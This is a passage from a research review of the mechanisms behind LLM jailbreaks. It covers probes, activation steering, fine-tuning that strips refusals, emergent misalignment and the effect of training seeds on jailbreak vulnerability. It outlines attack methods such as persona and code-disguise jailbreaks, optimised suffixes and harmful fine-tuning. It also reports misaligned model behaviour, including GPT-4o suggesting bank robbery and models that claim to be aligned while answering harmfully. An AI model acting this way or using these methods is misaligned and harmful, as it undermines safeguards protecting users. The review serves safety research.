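Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion from Ball and colleagues. They compiled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from the model's activations on a prompt whether the attempt would succeed. If all attacks worked through the same features, a probe trained on some methods should predict the success of others.

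A probe using averages over all layers was more than 80% accurate on the attack types it was trained on for three of the five models, and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Its accuracy on attack types left out of training was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. In an earlier version of the paper by Kirch, Field and Casper, a linear probe's accuracy on Gemma-7B fell from 93% on familiar attacks to 64% on new ones, and a small neural network's fell from 87% to 59%.

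The neural network nevertheless found features that affect behaviour. When the researchers used it to push Gemma's activations towards predicted success, harmful answers to plain requests rose from 17% to 74%, compared with 26% for the linear probe. Pushing the other way reduced them to 6%. Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features, many of which a single direction cannot capture. Probes transferred much better in Mistral, which the researchers describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. Perhaps attacks differ mainly in which part of safety training they defeat, and so differ less in a model with little safety training.

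Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, go further and seek a separate explanation for each successful jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, compares the jailbreak with the original request that the model refused. It searches for the smallest set of changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak that makes the model refuse again. Each change copies the value of one interpretable feature, at one token, from the original request.

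Testing every possible change would take too long, so the method estimates each one's effect. With v for the feature's direction, x for the jailbreak's activation at a token and y for the matching activation in the original, the estimate is

(g · v) × ((y − x) · v)

The vector g gives the rate at which the gap between the two prompts' first-token probabilities grows as x changes, so a negative estimate predicts a smaller gap, which is the goal. If the rate along one feature is −0.5 and the two activations differ by 2, multiplying these gives an estimate of −1. A more sensitive feature with a rate of −2 but a difference of only 0.3 gives −0.6, so the method changes the first feature. It then recalculates every estimate, because one change can alter the effects of others.

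In a Llama model, six changes were enough on average to restore refusal, while earlier methods often failed even after 20. Changes at the request's tokens mattered most in the early layers, while in later layers the method relied almost entirely on punctuation and the template tokens after the request. This is consistent with the view that the model assesses a request at the request's tokens and determines whether to refuse at the tokens that follow.

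A set of changes that restores refusal does not necessarily undo what the attack did. The search covers every token and many features, so several quite different sets might work for the same prompt. The search also targets only the first token of a refusal, which the work on shallow alignment suggests is often enough for the model to produce the rest.

### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, as a toy model shows. Each activation has two numbers, one for harm and one for refusal, and a plain harmful request is at (4, 4). A persona attack moves it to (4, 0), which removes refusal but leaves recognition of harm intact. A code disguise moves it to (0, 0), which removes both. The failures differ, but the two jailbreak vectors, (0, −4) and (−4, −4), have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Subtracting the code vector from the persona attack gives (8,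 4), and subtracting the persona vector from the code disguise gives (0, 4), so each correction restores the full refusal signal against the other attack.

Every jailbreak vector in Ball and colleagues' experiment points from a state where the model would refuse to one where it would comply. Subtracting the vector pushes the model back towards refusal, however the attack worked. Their result therefore shows that the same fix can work against different attacks. It is weaker evidence that the attacks share a mechanism, and the average cosines between the vectors, from 0.49 to 0.66, are consistent with either a shared mechanism or only a shared fix.

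The probes have the opposite problem, because they could transfer poorly to new attacks even if all the attacks worked through one mechanism. In Gemma, one attack succeeded 83% of the time, while 26 of the 35 attacks succeeded at most about 10% of the time. A probe trained on a mixture like this could do well just by identifying the attack and learning how often it works, which wouldn't help it with a new attack. We would therefore expect poor transfer if there were several mechanisms, but also if there were one and the probe had learned the wrong thing. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures within each attack type would remove this shortcut.

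The studies also use different models and take measurements at different points in the prompt, and the disagreement over rewording shows that such differences can matter. But the toy model can reconcile the two main findings without them. Attacks may produce a common outcome through partly different mechanisms, so a broad correction can work on most of them while a detector trained on one mechanism misses another. On present evidence, this seems more likely than a single mechanism or 35 separate ones.

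A better test would restore one signal at a time. If adding back only the harm signal stopped the code-disguise attack but not the persona attack, and this held in several models, the two attacks would break different steps. Grouping LOCA's explanations by attack type would also test this, provided that repeated searches on the same prompt gave similar explanations.

### Nonsense strings and a third class

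The domain-based taxonomy of 2025 keeps competing objectives and mismatched generalization and adds two categories, adversarial robustness and mixed attacks. The mixed category helps sort attacks but adds no new cause, since Wei and colleagues had already combined methods from both original categories in their strongest attack. Adversarial robustness is a more substantial addition. It covers inputs, such as nonsense suffixes, that a search has optimised to exploit a network's sensitivity to small changes.

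Gaps in safety training would explain why some gibberish suffix could jailbreak a model, but not why a particular one does. A defender of the two-way account could call these suffixes extreme examples of uncovered input, because safety training contains few requests followed by gibberish and the model can still process the request. However, most gibberish is equally absent from the safety data and presumably does not jailbreak anything.

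The suffixes also resemble prefix injection because both work through an affirmative opening, which is why Gu and colleagues could stop suffix attacks on Vicuna by fixing the first token. The two active heads in Llama 2 look like a conflict too. But prefix injection uses an instruction that the model was trained to follow, and a nonsense suffix contains no such instruction, so it is unclear what objective competes with safety before the affirmative opening appears. Calling the suffix an implicit instruction would make it fit the category, but only by treating the attack's success as evidence of the conflict.

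In a separate study of such suffixes, Ball and colleagues (2025) note that the strings often transfer to prompts and models for which nobody optimised them. This counts against the persona account's reply that the strings exploit bugs, unless many models have the same bug. The researchers identify three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer, while similarity in meaning between prompts matters much less. One of these properties involves shifts at right angles to the refusal direction, so suppressing refusal may be only part of what a successful suffix does.

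Developers could test whether a third class is needed by adding optimised strings to safety training, then running a new search against the trained model. If the search became much harder, and stayed so with other search methods, missing coverage would be a good explanation. If the search kept finding new strings about as easily, the weakness would lie in how the network responds to small changes, and training on more examples would only shift it to other strings. A third class would then be justified, because it would predict something that the other two do not. Until developers have run such a test, adversarial robustness is a good name for how attackers find these strings, but only a possible explanation of why they work.

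### The probability that training leaves

*Mission Impossible* (2024) approaches jailbreaking from a statistical perspective. One argument of this kind holds that alignment makes harmful answers rarer but does not remove them. It follows from InstructGPT's training objective without the term for pretraining text. For a given request, the probabilities that maximise this objective satisfy

P(answer) = B(answer) × exp(R(answer)/β) / Z

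where B is the base model's probability, R is the reward from human ratings, β is the weight on distance from the base model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An exponential is never zero, so any answer that the base model could give remains possible.

How possible depends on the numbers. If D is the amount by which a refusal's reward exceeds that of a harmful answer, then

odds of harm = (base model's odds of harm) × exp(−D/β)

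Suppose the base model is equally likely to refuse or answer harmfully, and D/β is 10. The aligned model then answers harmfully about once in 22,000 tries, so it is safe for an ordinary user. An attacker would need roughly 15,000 tries for an even chance of at least one success.

An attacker can improve these odds by changing either factor. A wrapper that makes harmful continuations 1,000 times as likely in the base model raises the probability of harm to about 4%. A disguise that hides the harm from the reward, so that D/β falls to 1, raises it to about 27%. Doing both raises it to more than 99%. The first change resembles competing objectives, because it strengthens the pressure to produce plausible text. The second resembles mismatched generalization, because the preference for refusal no longer applies fully. In this idealised model, the two classes correspond to separate factors in one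 product, and a single prompt can change both. That would explain why combined attacks work so well and why many attacks do not fit neatly into either class.

The argument is limited because softmax gives every token a probability above zero anyway, and software that samples only from the likeliest tokens can remove very rare ones. The formula also assumes that training found the best possible probabilities for the request. Training scores only a limited set of requests, and the formula can't be used to predict how much of the preference for refusal the model will retain on an optimised string that was never scored.

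## What fine-tuning damage shows about the three accounts

The attacks discussed so far leave a model's parameters unchanged. Anyone who can train the model further can change those parameters, and the resulting model may answer plain harmful requests, with no wrapper, code or nonsense string.

The two-way account explains a failure by what is unusual about the prompt, so it has trouble explaining why a model complies with blunt requests after the extra training. Safety training covers blunt requests best, and the model resisted the pull to comply with them before the extra training.

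Defenders could extend the account by treating fine-tuning as one more objective. Ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty for moving away from the aligned model. If the new data reward harmful answers, they compete with the earlier safety training, which is no longer being applied. If the new data are harmless, they contain no harmful requests, so the model gets no further training in refusing them. If this is right, adding a penalty for moving away from the aligned model should preserve safety. The extension does not predict which part of the model will change.

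The three accounts predict different effects from fine-tuning. If safety is concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer, fine-tuning should change those tokens most, and protecting them should preserve refusals. If harm recognition and refusal are separate steps, a model that refuses less after fine-tuning should still recognise harm. If refusal is a trait of the Assistant persona, training that removes it should change other traits too.

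### The first tokens change most

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2 model to comply with harmful requests. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The fine-tuned model diverged from the aligned model much more at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

When an aligned model is fine-tuned on compliant answers, the opening words produce the largest updates. Fine-tuning minimises −ln p for each token of the training answers, where p is the probability that the model gives to that token. An aligned model might give a compliant first word a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. Once the answer is under way, a typical token might have a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.7.

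A large change at the opening is weak evidence by itself, since any training that turns refusals into answers has to change the first word. The small changes later on are stronger evidence, because if safety training had also taught the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, fine-tuning would have had to undo that too.

Qi and colleagues then tested whether protecting the opening would preserve safety. They multiplied each token's contribution to the training update by a weight

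w = 2 / (1 + exp(βd))

where d is the log of the token's current probability minus the log of its probability in the aligned model, and β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start, d is 0 and w is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Once d reaches 1, w is about 0.24 if β is 2, but still 0.95 if β is 0.1. They used a strong constraint on the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest.

Harmful fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama-2 to 88.9% without the constraint, but to only 4.6% with it. In Gemma, the rates were 81.6% without it and 1.9% with it. For two other kinds of harmful fine-tuning, the rates ranged from 79.5% to 90.9% without the constraint and from 1.9% to 10.9% with it.

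The constraint also helped when the training data were harmless. Teaching Llama-2 to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers to 23.4% without the constraint and 3.2% with it, and the summaries were almost as good. The constraint reduced performance more on mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

The models still refused most plain requests, even though the later tokens were nearly free to change. This strongly supports the claim that the opening controls refusal of plain requests. It also fits the extended two-way account, because the constraint supplies the missing pull towards the aligned model. The result doesn't show whether the constrained models had any safety beyond the opening, but a forced opening would test this.

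Safety training that reaches further into the answer can reduce the damage from fine-tuning but does not prevent it. The Llama-2 model that Qi and colleagues trained on recovery examples lost less safety during harmless fine-tuning than the original did. Harmful fine-tuning could still remove its safety, although it was less effective in several cases.

### Harm recognition after fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues report that training models to accept harmful instructions had "minimal impact" on the models' internal harm signal. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses this signal, so it still worked on the fine-tuned models. They write the opposite in their forum summary, that the models still viewed the instructions as *harmless*, but this is apparently a slip, since they report in the paper's abstract and on the project page that the harm signal survived.

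The project page adds a claim missing from the abstract, that fine-tuning hardly changed the models' internal "beliefs" about refusal either. If this is right, the failure happened even later than the separate-steps account suggests, somewhere between the refusal signal and the answer.

The harm signal might also survive fine-tuning for a reason unrelated to harm. Chang and colleagues found that a harm direction can mostly measure how the instruction ends. Fine-tuning is unlikely to change how a model represents a full stop, so such a signal would persist whether or not the model still recognised harm. One way to avoid this problem is to ask the fine-tuned model whether the request is harmful.

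### Three routes to harmful compliance

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, did this with versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that had lost their refusals in three ways. One version of each model came from reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful compliance, and another from supervised training to imitate harmful answers. For the third, they edited the parameters to remove the refusal direction permanently.

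All the altered versions were about equally harmful, so counting harmful answers alone would have done little to distinguish them. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the original Qwen model averaged 1.04 and 1.60 on two standard sets of plain requests, while its altered versions averaged between 4.59 and 4.98. The Llama results followed the same pattern.

Kabir and Tiganj then had each version rate harmful requests, without answering them, on how clearly they violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse them, and how much usable harmful guidance they called for. In another test, they instructed the models to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering it. The table gives the results, with harm scores before and after adding this instruction.

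| | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of harmful requests | Close to the original model | Collapsed | Weaker in Qwen, close to the original in Llama |
| Harm score with reflection, Qwen | 4.99 → 1.53 | 4.54 → 4.29 | Moderate fall |
| Harm score with reflection, Llama | 4.98 → 2.56 | 4.83 → 4.78 | Larger fall |
| Mathematics, Qwen (originally 71.3%) | 69.4% | 9.1% | 69.4% |
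| Mathematics, Llama (originally 84.6%) | 81.5% | 0.7% | 84.2% |
| Restoring the refusal direction | Partial repair | Almost no effect | Strong repair |

The models changed by reinforcement learning are the clearest case so far of recognition without refusal. They rated requests as serious violations that a safe assistant should refuse, but answered the same requests when asked directly. This evidence does not depend on a harm direction, so it avoids the problem with punctuation. But the ratings covered only harmful requests, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored just as well. Having the models rate harmless requests too would show whether they were doing this.

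The reflection result suggests that these models could still use what they recognised. The instruction to consider whether a safe assistant should refuse was a strong hint, though. A model trained to follow instructions might respond to the hint itself. It might also return to the Assistant persona once the prompt mentions a safe assistant. An instruction to assess only the request's likely consequences, with no mention of assistants or refusing, would better test whether recognition alone can restore safety.

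Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the imitation-trained models had lost their internal representation of safety violations. That goes further than the evidence, because the training had badly damaged other abilities too. Qwen's score for following instructions fell from 68.9% to 24.9%, and Llama's from 60.3% to 23.6%. A model this damaged might rate a request incorrectly, or ignore an instruction to reflect, even if it still represented the harm internally. Zhao and colleagues measured the internal signal, while Kabir and Tiganj measured the model's stated judgement, so their results for fine-tuned models need not conflict.

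The repair experiment looks inside the models. With v for the original model's refusal direction, scaled to length one, Kabir and Tiganj changed an altered model's activation h to

h′ = h + λ(b − t)v

where b and t are the lengths of the original and altered models' activations along v, and λ is the strength of the repair. If b is 5 and t is 1, a repair with λ = 1 adds 4 units of the refusal direction. If t is already 4, it adds only 1.

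Restoring the direction worked well, as expected, in the models from which it had been deleted. The models trained by reinforcement learning had kept much more of the normal difference between harmful and harmless requests along this direction than the imitation-trained models had, but restoring the rest repaired them only partly. Their main fault is therefore probably in how they use the refusal signal. Their activations also stayed close to the original model's in the early layers and diverged mainly in later ones. In the imitation-trained models, activations differed substantially throughout, and restoring the direction did almost nothing.

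Reinforcement learning on a single category of harm, such as deception or violence, also made the models comply with harmful requests across 16 categories, with an average harm score of about 4.6. The one notable exception was the models trained on privacy violations. Zhao and colleagues had suggested that this kind of spread occurs because models represent refusal in much the same way across categories but represent harm differently, so training that alters refusal in one category alters it in the others. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* offers another possible reason. It reports, from experiments that deleted selected weights, that many types of harmful output depend on one compact set of weights, distinct from those behind harmless abilities.

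The persona account predicts that a change in compliance will spread to the rest of the model's character. Personality questionnaires gave it limited support. Imitation changed the models' answers most. After reinforcement learning, Qwen's answers stayed close to the original on ordinary personality traits but moved more on "dark" traits such as narcissism. Llama changed more, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 55.0% to 45.0%, while Qwen's fell from 62.9% to 60.0%. A model can evidently learn to answer nearly any harmful request with only a modest change in its other traits. Zhong and Li's compliant direction was nearly unrelated to the Assistant Axis, which supports the same conclusion.

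### When narrow training changes the whole character

The persona account explains *emergent misalignment* much better. This is when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o, after being trained to give incorrect advice on car maintenance, suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

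No one had asked for anything harmful, so neither a missing refusal opening nor a gap between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it explains this. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before the narrow training, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, all in a few specific areas. Afterwards it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training. So a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests need not have a malicious character, and narrow training can give it one even if it has had no safety training.

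Marks and colleagues explain the spread with the persona selection model. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training a model on such code also makes other malicious behaviour more likely.

Wang and colleagues looked for this character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after the narrow training, then steered the model with each. The *toxic persona* feature had the strongest effect on misalignment. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and is also strongly active on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned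 ones, and in some cases appeared before ordinary tests found any misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas and deception and weakened features for safety and the Assistant's identity. They traced the features that affect behaviour back to web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on the same content as replies to instructions did. The persona account can explain the difference, since the replies are evidence about the Assistant rather than about a villain in a story.

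The damage is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o by training it on a few hundred good examples. Even training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original insecure code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%. This suggests that the Assistant persona was still available and had only become less likely.

### How coherent is the new character?

If fine-tuning selects a malicious character, that character should show up consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* with six narrowly harmful versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. They asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system.

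The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code and on bad legal and security advice chose the aligned system every time, although they also gave harmful answers. Judged by the worst of ten answers to each question, the legal version was harmful on 92% of questions and the security version on 97%. When shown one of its own answers beside an alternative, the insecure-code version picked out its own 97% of the time if it was harmless, but only 14% if it was very harmful.

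The persona account would fit either answer to the question if its supporters said that these versions play a deceiver, who naturally claims to be good. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training strengthens the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. Their preliminary finding that the two have nearly perpendicular directions supports this and makes "a malicious character" look more like a loose bundle of traits.

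Harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to play characters at all. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer questionnaires as 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme rating on 73% of answers, up from 19%. Training on secure code raised the share to 48%, so part of the effect comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Models trained on insecure code also answered less consistently when they played the same person and were asked the same question repeatedly, and a substantial part of this change appeared in the secure-code versions too.

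To see whether the characters had become less distinct internally, Costa and Vicente measured how many directions the activations for different personas effectively use:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here each λ is the variance along one independent direction. Two directions with a variance of 1 each give 4/2 = 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. In Qwen3-235B, this number was lower after training on insecure code than in the original model or the version trained on secure code, most clearly in the final layers. A purely persona-based explanation, in which training only changes which character is most likely, would leave out this loss.

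### Inoculation and the training objective

*Inoculation prompting* changes what a training example implies about the Assistant. When the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Suppose a malicious Assistant would insert a flaw unasked 50% of the time and a well-meaning one 5% of the time. Each unrequested flaw multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by ten. If both would insert the flaw when asked, a requested flaw leaves the odds unchanged.

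The persona account explains this result strikingly well, because the code itself stays the same. But a simpler explanation is that the model learns to insert flaws only when it sees the instruction, whatever the instruction implies about character. Training with a consistent but meaningless phrase in place of the instruction would help distinguish the two explanations. If the phrase worked equally well, the effect would not require the model to infer anything about the Assistant's motives.

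In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared inoculation with five other training objectives on harmless data, such as mathematics and legal questions. With little training, the objective made hardly any difference to safety. With more, ordinary supervised training and direct preference optimisation made Llama-3.1-8B increasingly vulnerable to a persona jailbreak, more so than the other objectives did.

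Inoculation limited this vulnerability but not persona drift, which Vennemeyer and colleagues measured by how much the model agreed with statements expressing dark traits. With inoculation, drift was about as large as under ordinary supervised training. Penalising the model for moving away from its original version prevented detectable drift. So did ORPO, an objective that combines imitation with a preference for safe replies over unsafe ones. The data were harmless and contained little bad behaviour for inoculation to excuse, so the experiment doesn't directly test how inoculation affects emergent misalignment.

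The results on persona drift are easier to trust than those on jailbreaks. Jailbreak attacks on models trained on mathematics succeeded 8.5% of the time after ordinary supervised training, 10.1% after inoculation and 11.5% with the penalty, averaged over five jailbreaks and all amounts of training. Only ORPO did better than ordinary supervised training, at 6.8%. On the other three datasets, every objective averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%. Averaging could obscure differences that appear only after long training, but these results do not show a general advantage for inoculation or the penalty.

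The penalty kept the persona steady without making the model more resistant on average, which is hard to explain if refusal is simply one of the persona's traits. The result is also hard to reconcile with the extended two-way account, which predicted that a pull towards the aligned model would preserve safety. The early-token constraint did preserve safety, but Qi and colleagues concentrated the pull on the tokens where refusals begin and tested plain requests instead of jailbreaks.

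### Kind of training or amount of training

Different kinds of training seem to break different steps. Reinforcement learning left harm recognition and much of the refusal signal in place but stopped them from controlling the answer, which favours the account with separate steps. Removing the refusal direction breaks a known step by design, so it shows that the step matters but not that ordinary training would break it. The early-token results favour shallow alignment as an account of how supervised fine-tuning first removes refusals. None of these results contradicts the extended two-way account, because they show where in the model a new objective takes effect.

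The contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation is less secure. Qi and colleagues found that imitation changed mostly the first tokens of an answer, whereas Kabir and Tiganj found damage throughout the model. The first study measured outputs and the second measured activations, but the amount of training may explain more of the difference. Llama-2 was already highly harmful after six steps, while the imitation-trained models in the three-route comparison had nearly lost the ability to do arithmetic. Two equally harmful models can be damaged to different degrees, because the harm score cannot rise much further once a model answers almost everything. Researchers could stop imitation training as soon as it matched reinforcement learning on harmfulness, then repeat the ratings and the reflection test. If the model could still name the harm, the collapse would be due to too much training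 rather than to imitation itself.

Emergent misalignment is the strongest example so far of a failure that the two-way account doesn't cover. It appears in models that never had safety training, on questions that don't call for refusal, so it can't come from another objective outweighing safety or from a gap in what safety training covered. The persona account predicts that the misalignment will spread across topics, but not that some of the resulting models will describe themselves as aligned.

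## Differences between identically trained models

The accounts so far trace a model's weaknesses to its data, its objectives or the structure it learned from them. If nothing else mattered, two models trained on the same data by the same method would be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues tested this prediction and found that such models are vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks.

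In pretraining, a number called the *seed* determines a model's random starting parameters and the order of the text it learns from. This randomness seems to matter little for ordinary ability. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and found language modelling largely stable across them, with some exceptions. However, the study covered only models without refusal training, so it doesn't show whether refusal is equally stable.

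### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

The base models came from *DataDecide* (2025), which pretrained small models on 25 *data recipes*. Each recipe is a collection of text together with choices about how to filter it, remove duplicates and mix sources. Each recipe has three base models with one billion parameters, whose pretraining runs differed only in their random seed. Chang and colleagues gave two copies of each of the 75 base models the same safety training, but with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Each model then wrote 20 replies to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and another language model judged which replies were refusals.

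Each model has a profile of 3,212 rates, one per prompt, giving the share of replies that did not refuse. Chang and colleagues compared models by correlating their profiles. The correlation measures whether two models fail more on the same prompts, but not how often they fail overall, which the average rate measures. If one model's rates on three prompts are 10%, 30% and 50%, and another's are 30%, 50% and 70%, the correlation is 1, although the second model fails much more often.

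Even a single model is inconsistent from one reply to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated prompts with different sampling seeds and found that between 12% and 24% of them, depending on the model, got both refusals and compliant replies at a temperature of 1, the setting Chang and colleagues used. With only 20 replies per prompt, this noise would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly. The standard correction divides the measured correlation r by the square root of the two models' reliabilities:

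corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

A model's reliability ρ is the expected correlation between its profile and a repeat measurement of that profile. To estimate it, Chang and colleagues split the 20 replies into two halves, correlated the two profiles, and adjusted for the smaller samples. The adjustment turns a correlation of c between halves into 2c/(1 + c), so 0.82 becomes about 0.90. If two models each have a reliability of 0.9 and their measured correlation is 0.73, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.73/√(0.9 × 0.9), or 0.811.

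### Which jailbreaks work on which model

| | Same pretraining run, new safety training | New run, same data | New run, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| The same, without the effects of template and request | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
| A prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model also does on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
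| A template's lead of 10 to 20 points over another is reversed | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and different data lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run.

Many of the prompts combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates written by people. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run but had separate safety training, and in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Given a model's profile, Chang and colleagues could also pick out the other model from the same pretraining run every time, and 98% of the time when they used just 50 random prompts.

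But 0.811 is still a high correlation. One run's rates account for about two-thirds of the variation in another's (0.811² ≈ 0.66). Much of this agreement exists because some templates work on nearly every model and some requests are easy to get answered on any model. The second row of the table removes both effects, leaving only the response to a particular pairing of template and request, and two runs agree much less on this. Chance mostly makes a given jailbreak somewhat more or less effective, and it rarely reverses the result. Only about 0.2% of prompts worked at least 90% of the time on one run and at most 10% of the time on another with the same data.

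The judge labelled 53% of the replies as non-refusals, but a human audit put the figure at about 28%. Models from the same run write very similar replies, so an error the judge repeated on both would raise their correlation. To check for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models without knowing which model had written them. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. By the judge's labels, the difference on the same replies was 0.203. The judge may therefore exaggerate the effect of the run, but the effect also appears in the human labels.

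### The same seed, run again

Reusing the seed did little to reproduce a model's weaknesses to jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, and jailbreak success correlated at 0.844 on average between pairs of the three models. For the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models from different seeds and 0.985 between models from a single run. In other reruns, they fixed only the starting parameters or only the order of the data, and neither made a detectable difference.

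The likely reason is that graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes how the results are rounded. Training amplifies the differences. In a short test, the parameters of runs with the same seed differed by a few parts in a million after the first step. By the end of a full run, the rerun's parameters were 94% as far from the original's as the parameters of a run with a different seed were. So "chance" here includes rounding errors that developers do not normally control.

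### A change of safety data

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same safety examples, so the result might have been specific to those examples. Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples used in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public collections and repeated the comparison for one recipe. The gap between models from the same run and models from different runs was 0.178, almost the same as the 0.175 with the original examples.

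When two models shared a pretraining run but had different safety data, their profiles correlated at only 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models with different runs and the same safety data. Chang and colleagues had predicted that models sharing a run would have the higher correlation. Which jailbreaks work therefore depends more on the safety data than on the pretraining run, at least for this pair of datasets.

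Most of the disagreement was on prompts from one collection, WildJailbreak, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on the human-written templates. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, but the replacement data did not. Mismatched generalization would predict that the pattern of failures changes most where the coverage of safety training changes, as happened here.

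However, the average non-refusal rate was lower in the models with the replacement data, falling from 49% to 25% by the judge's count. Chang and colleagues had expected otherwise. Some of the fall may reflect the judge's errors, which could differ between the two sets of models. Still, a simple version of the coverage explanation would predict more failures after examples of a type of jailbreak are removed, unless the new examples teach refusal better in some other way.

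### How often a model fails

Training data seems to affect how often a model fails more than the pattern of its failures, much of which may be due to chance. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in models' average non-refusal rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the safety examples.

The first half of that conclusion is weak. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. With a different judge, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%. After correction for the judge's errors, the recipes' average rates also ranged only from about 25% to 35%. The second half is much better supported, because the effect of the run on the pattern held up under both judges.

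Other work has measured how far seeds move the overall rate when they affect only later training:

- Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned models on harmless data with five seeds per setup. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that a model fulfilled was anywhere from 73% to 82%, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every setup.
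- *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points in attack success rate across three seeds.
- *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds on an eight-billion-parameter model. The rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points and refusals of harmless requests by up to 8, while changes to the training data had much larger effects.

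These results agree fairly well with those of Chang and colleagues, who found that the order of the safety examples moved the average rate by about 2.1 points (one standard deviation) and the pretraining run by about 2.7. A researcher who wants to know a recipe's typical rate can average over n pretraining runs, each given safety training k times. The standard error is then

√(2.7²/n + 2.1²/(n × k))

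Evaluating a recipe with one model gives an error of about 3.4 points. Repeating the safety training four times on the same base model reduces the error only to 2.9 points, because all four copies inherit that base model. Training three base models separately and safety-training each once reduces it to 2.0. Errors of this size matter when recipes differ by only a few points. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, their ranking disagreed with the six-model averages 23% of the time.

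### Similar recipes and small models

Changing the training data may have had little effect on the pattern of failures partly because the datasets were similar. Several recipes filter the same collection in different ways, and three mix two of the others in different proportions. The most unusual recipe keeps only the 3% of documents in a collection that a classifier ranks highest for educational text. Models trained on it had a correlation of only 0.647 with models trained on other recipes. For this recipe, a new run alone lowered the correlation by 0.179, and changing the data lowered it by a further 0.146, nearly as much.

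None of the recipes was designed to vary the text about safety in a model's training data, and a small amount of such text can matter. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took one partly pretrained model and continued its pretraining in six ways, each with 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, about 1% of the amount it had already been trained on. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the six versions refused harmful requests about equally often. All of them then went through the same preference training, which aimed at general helpfulness. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the version last pretrained on ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the version last pretrained on harmful scenarios with critiques and safer revisions.

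The protection appeared only when the safety text came last. This is consistent with the finding that data order made no detectable difference, because those reruns shuffled the same mixture, whereas here one kind of text was concentrated at the end. Pretraining data can therefore leave a difference that ordinary refusal tests do not detect. An observer who didn't know about the last 500 million tokens might have attributed the later difference to chance.

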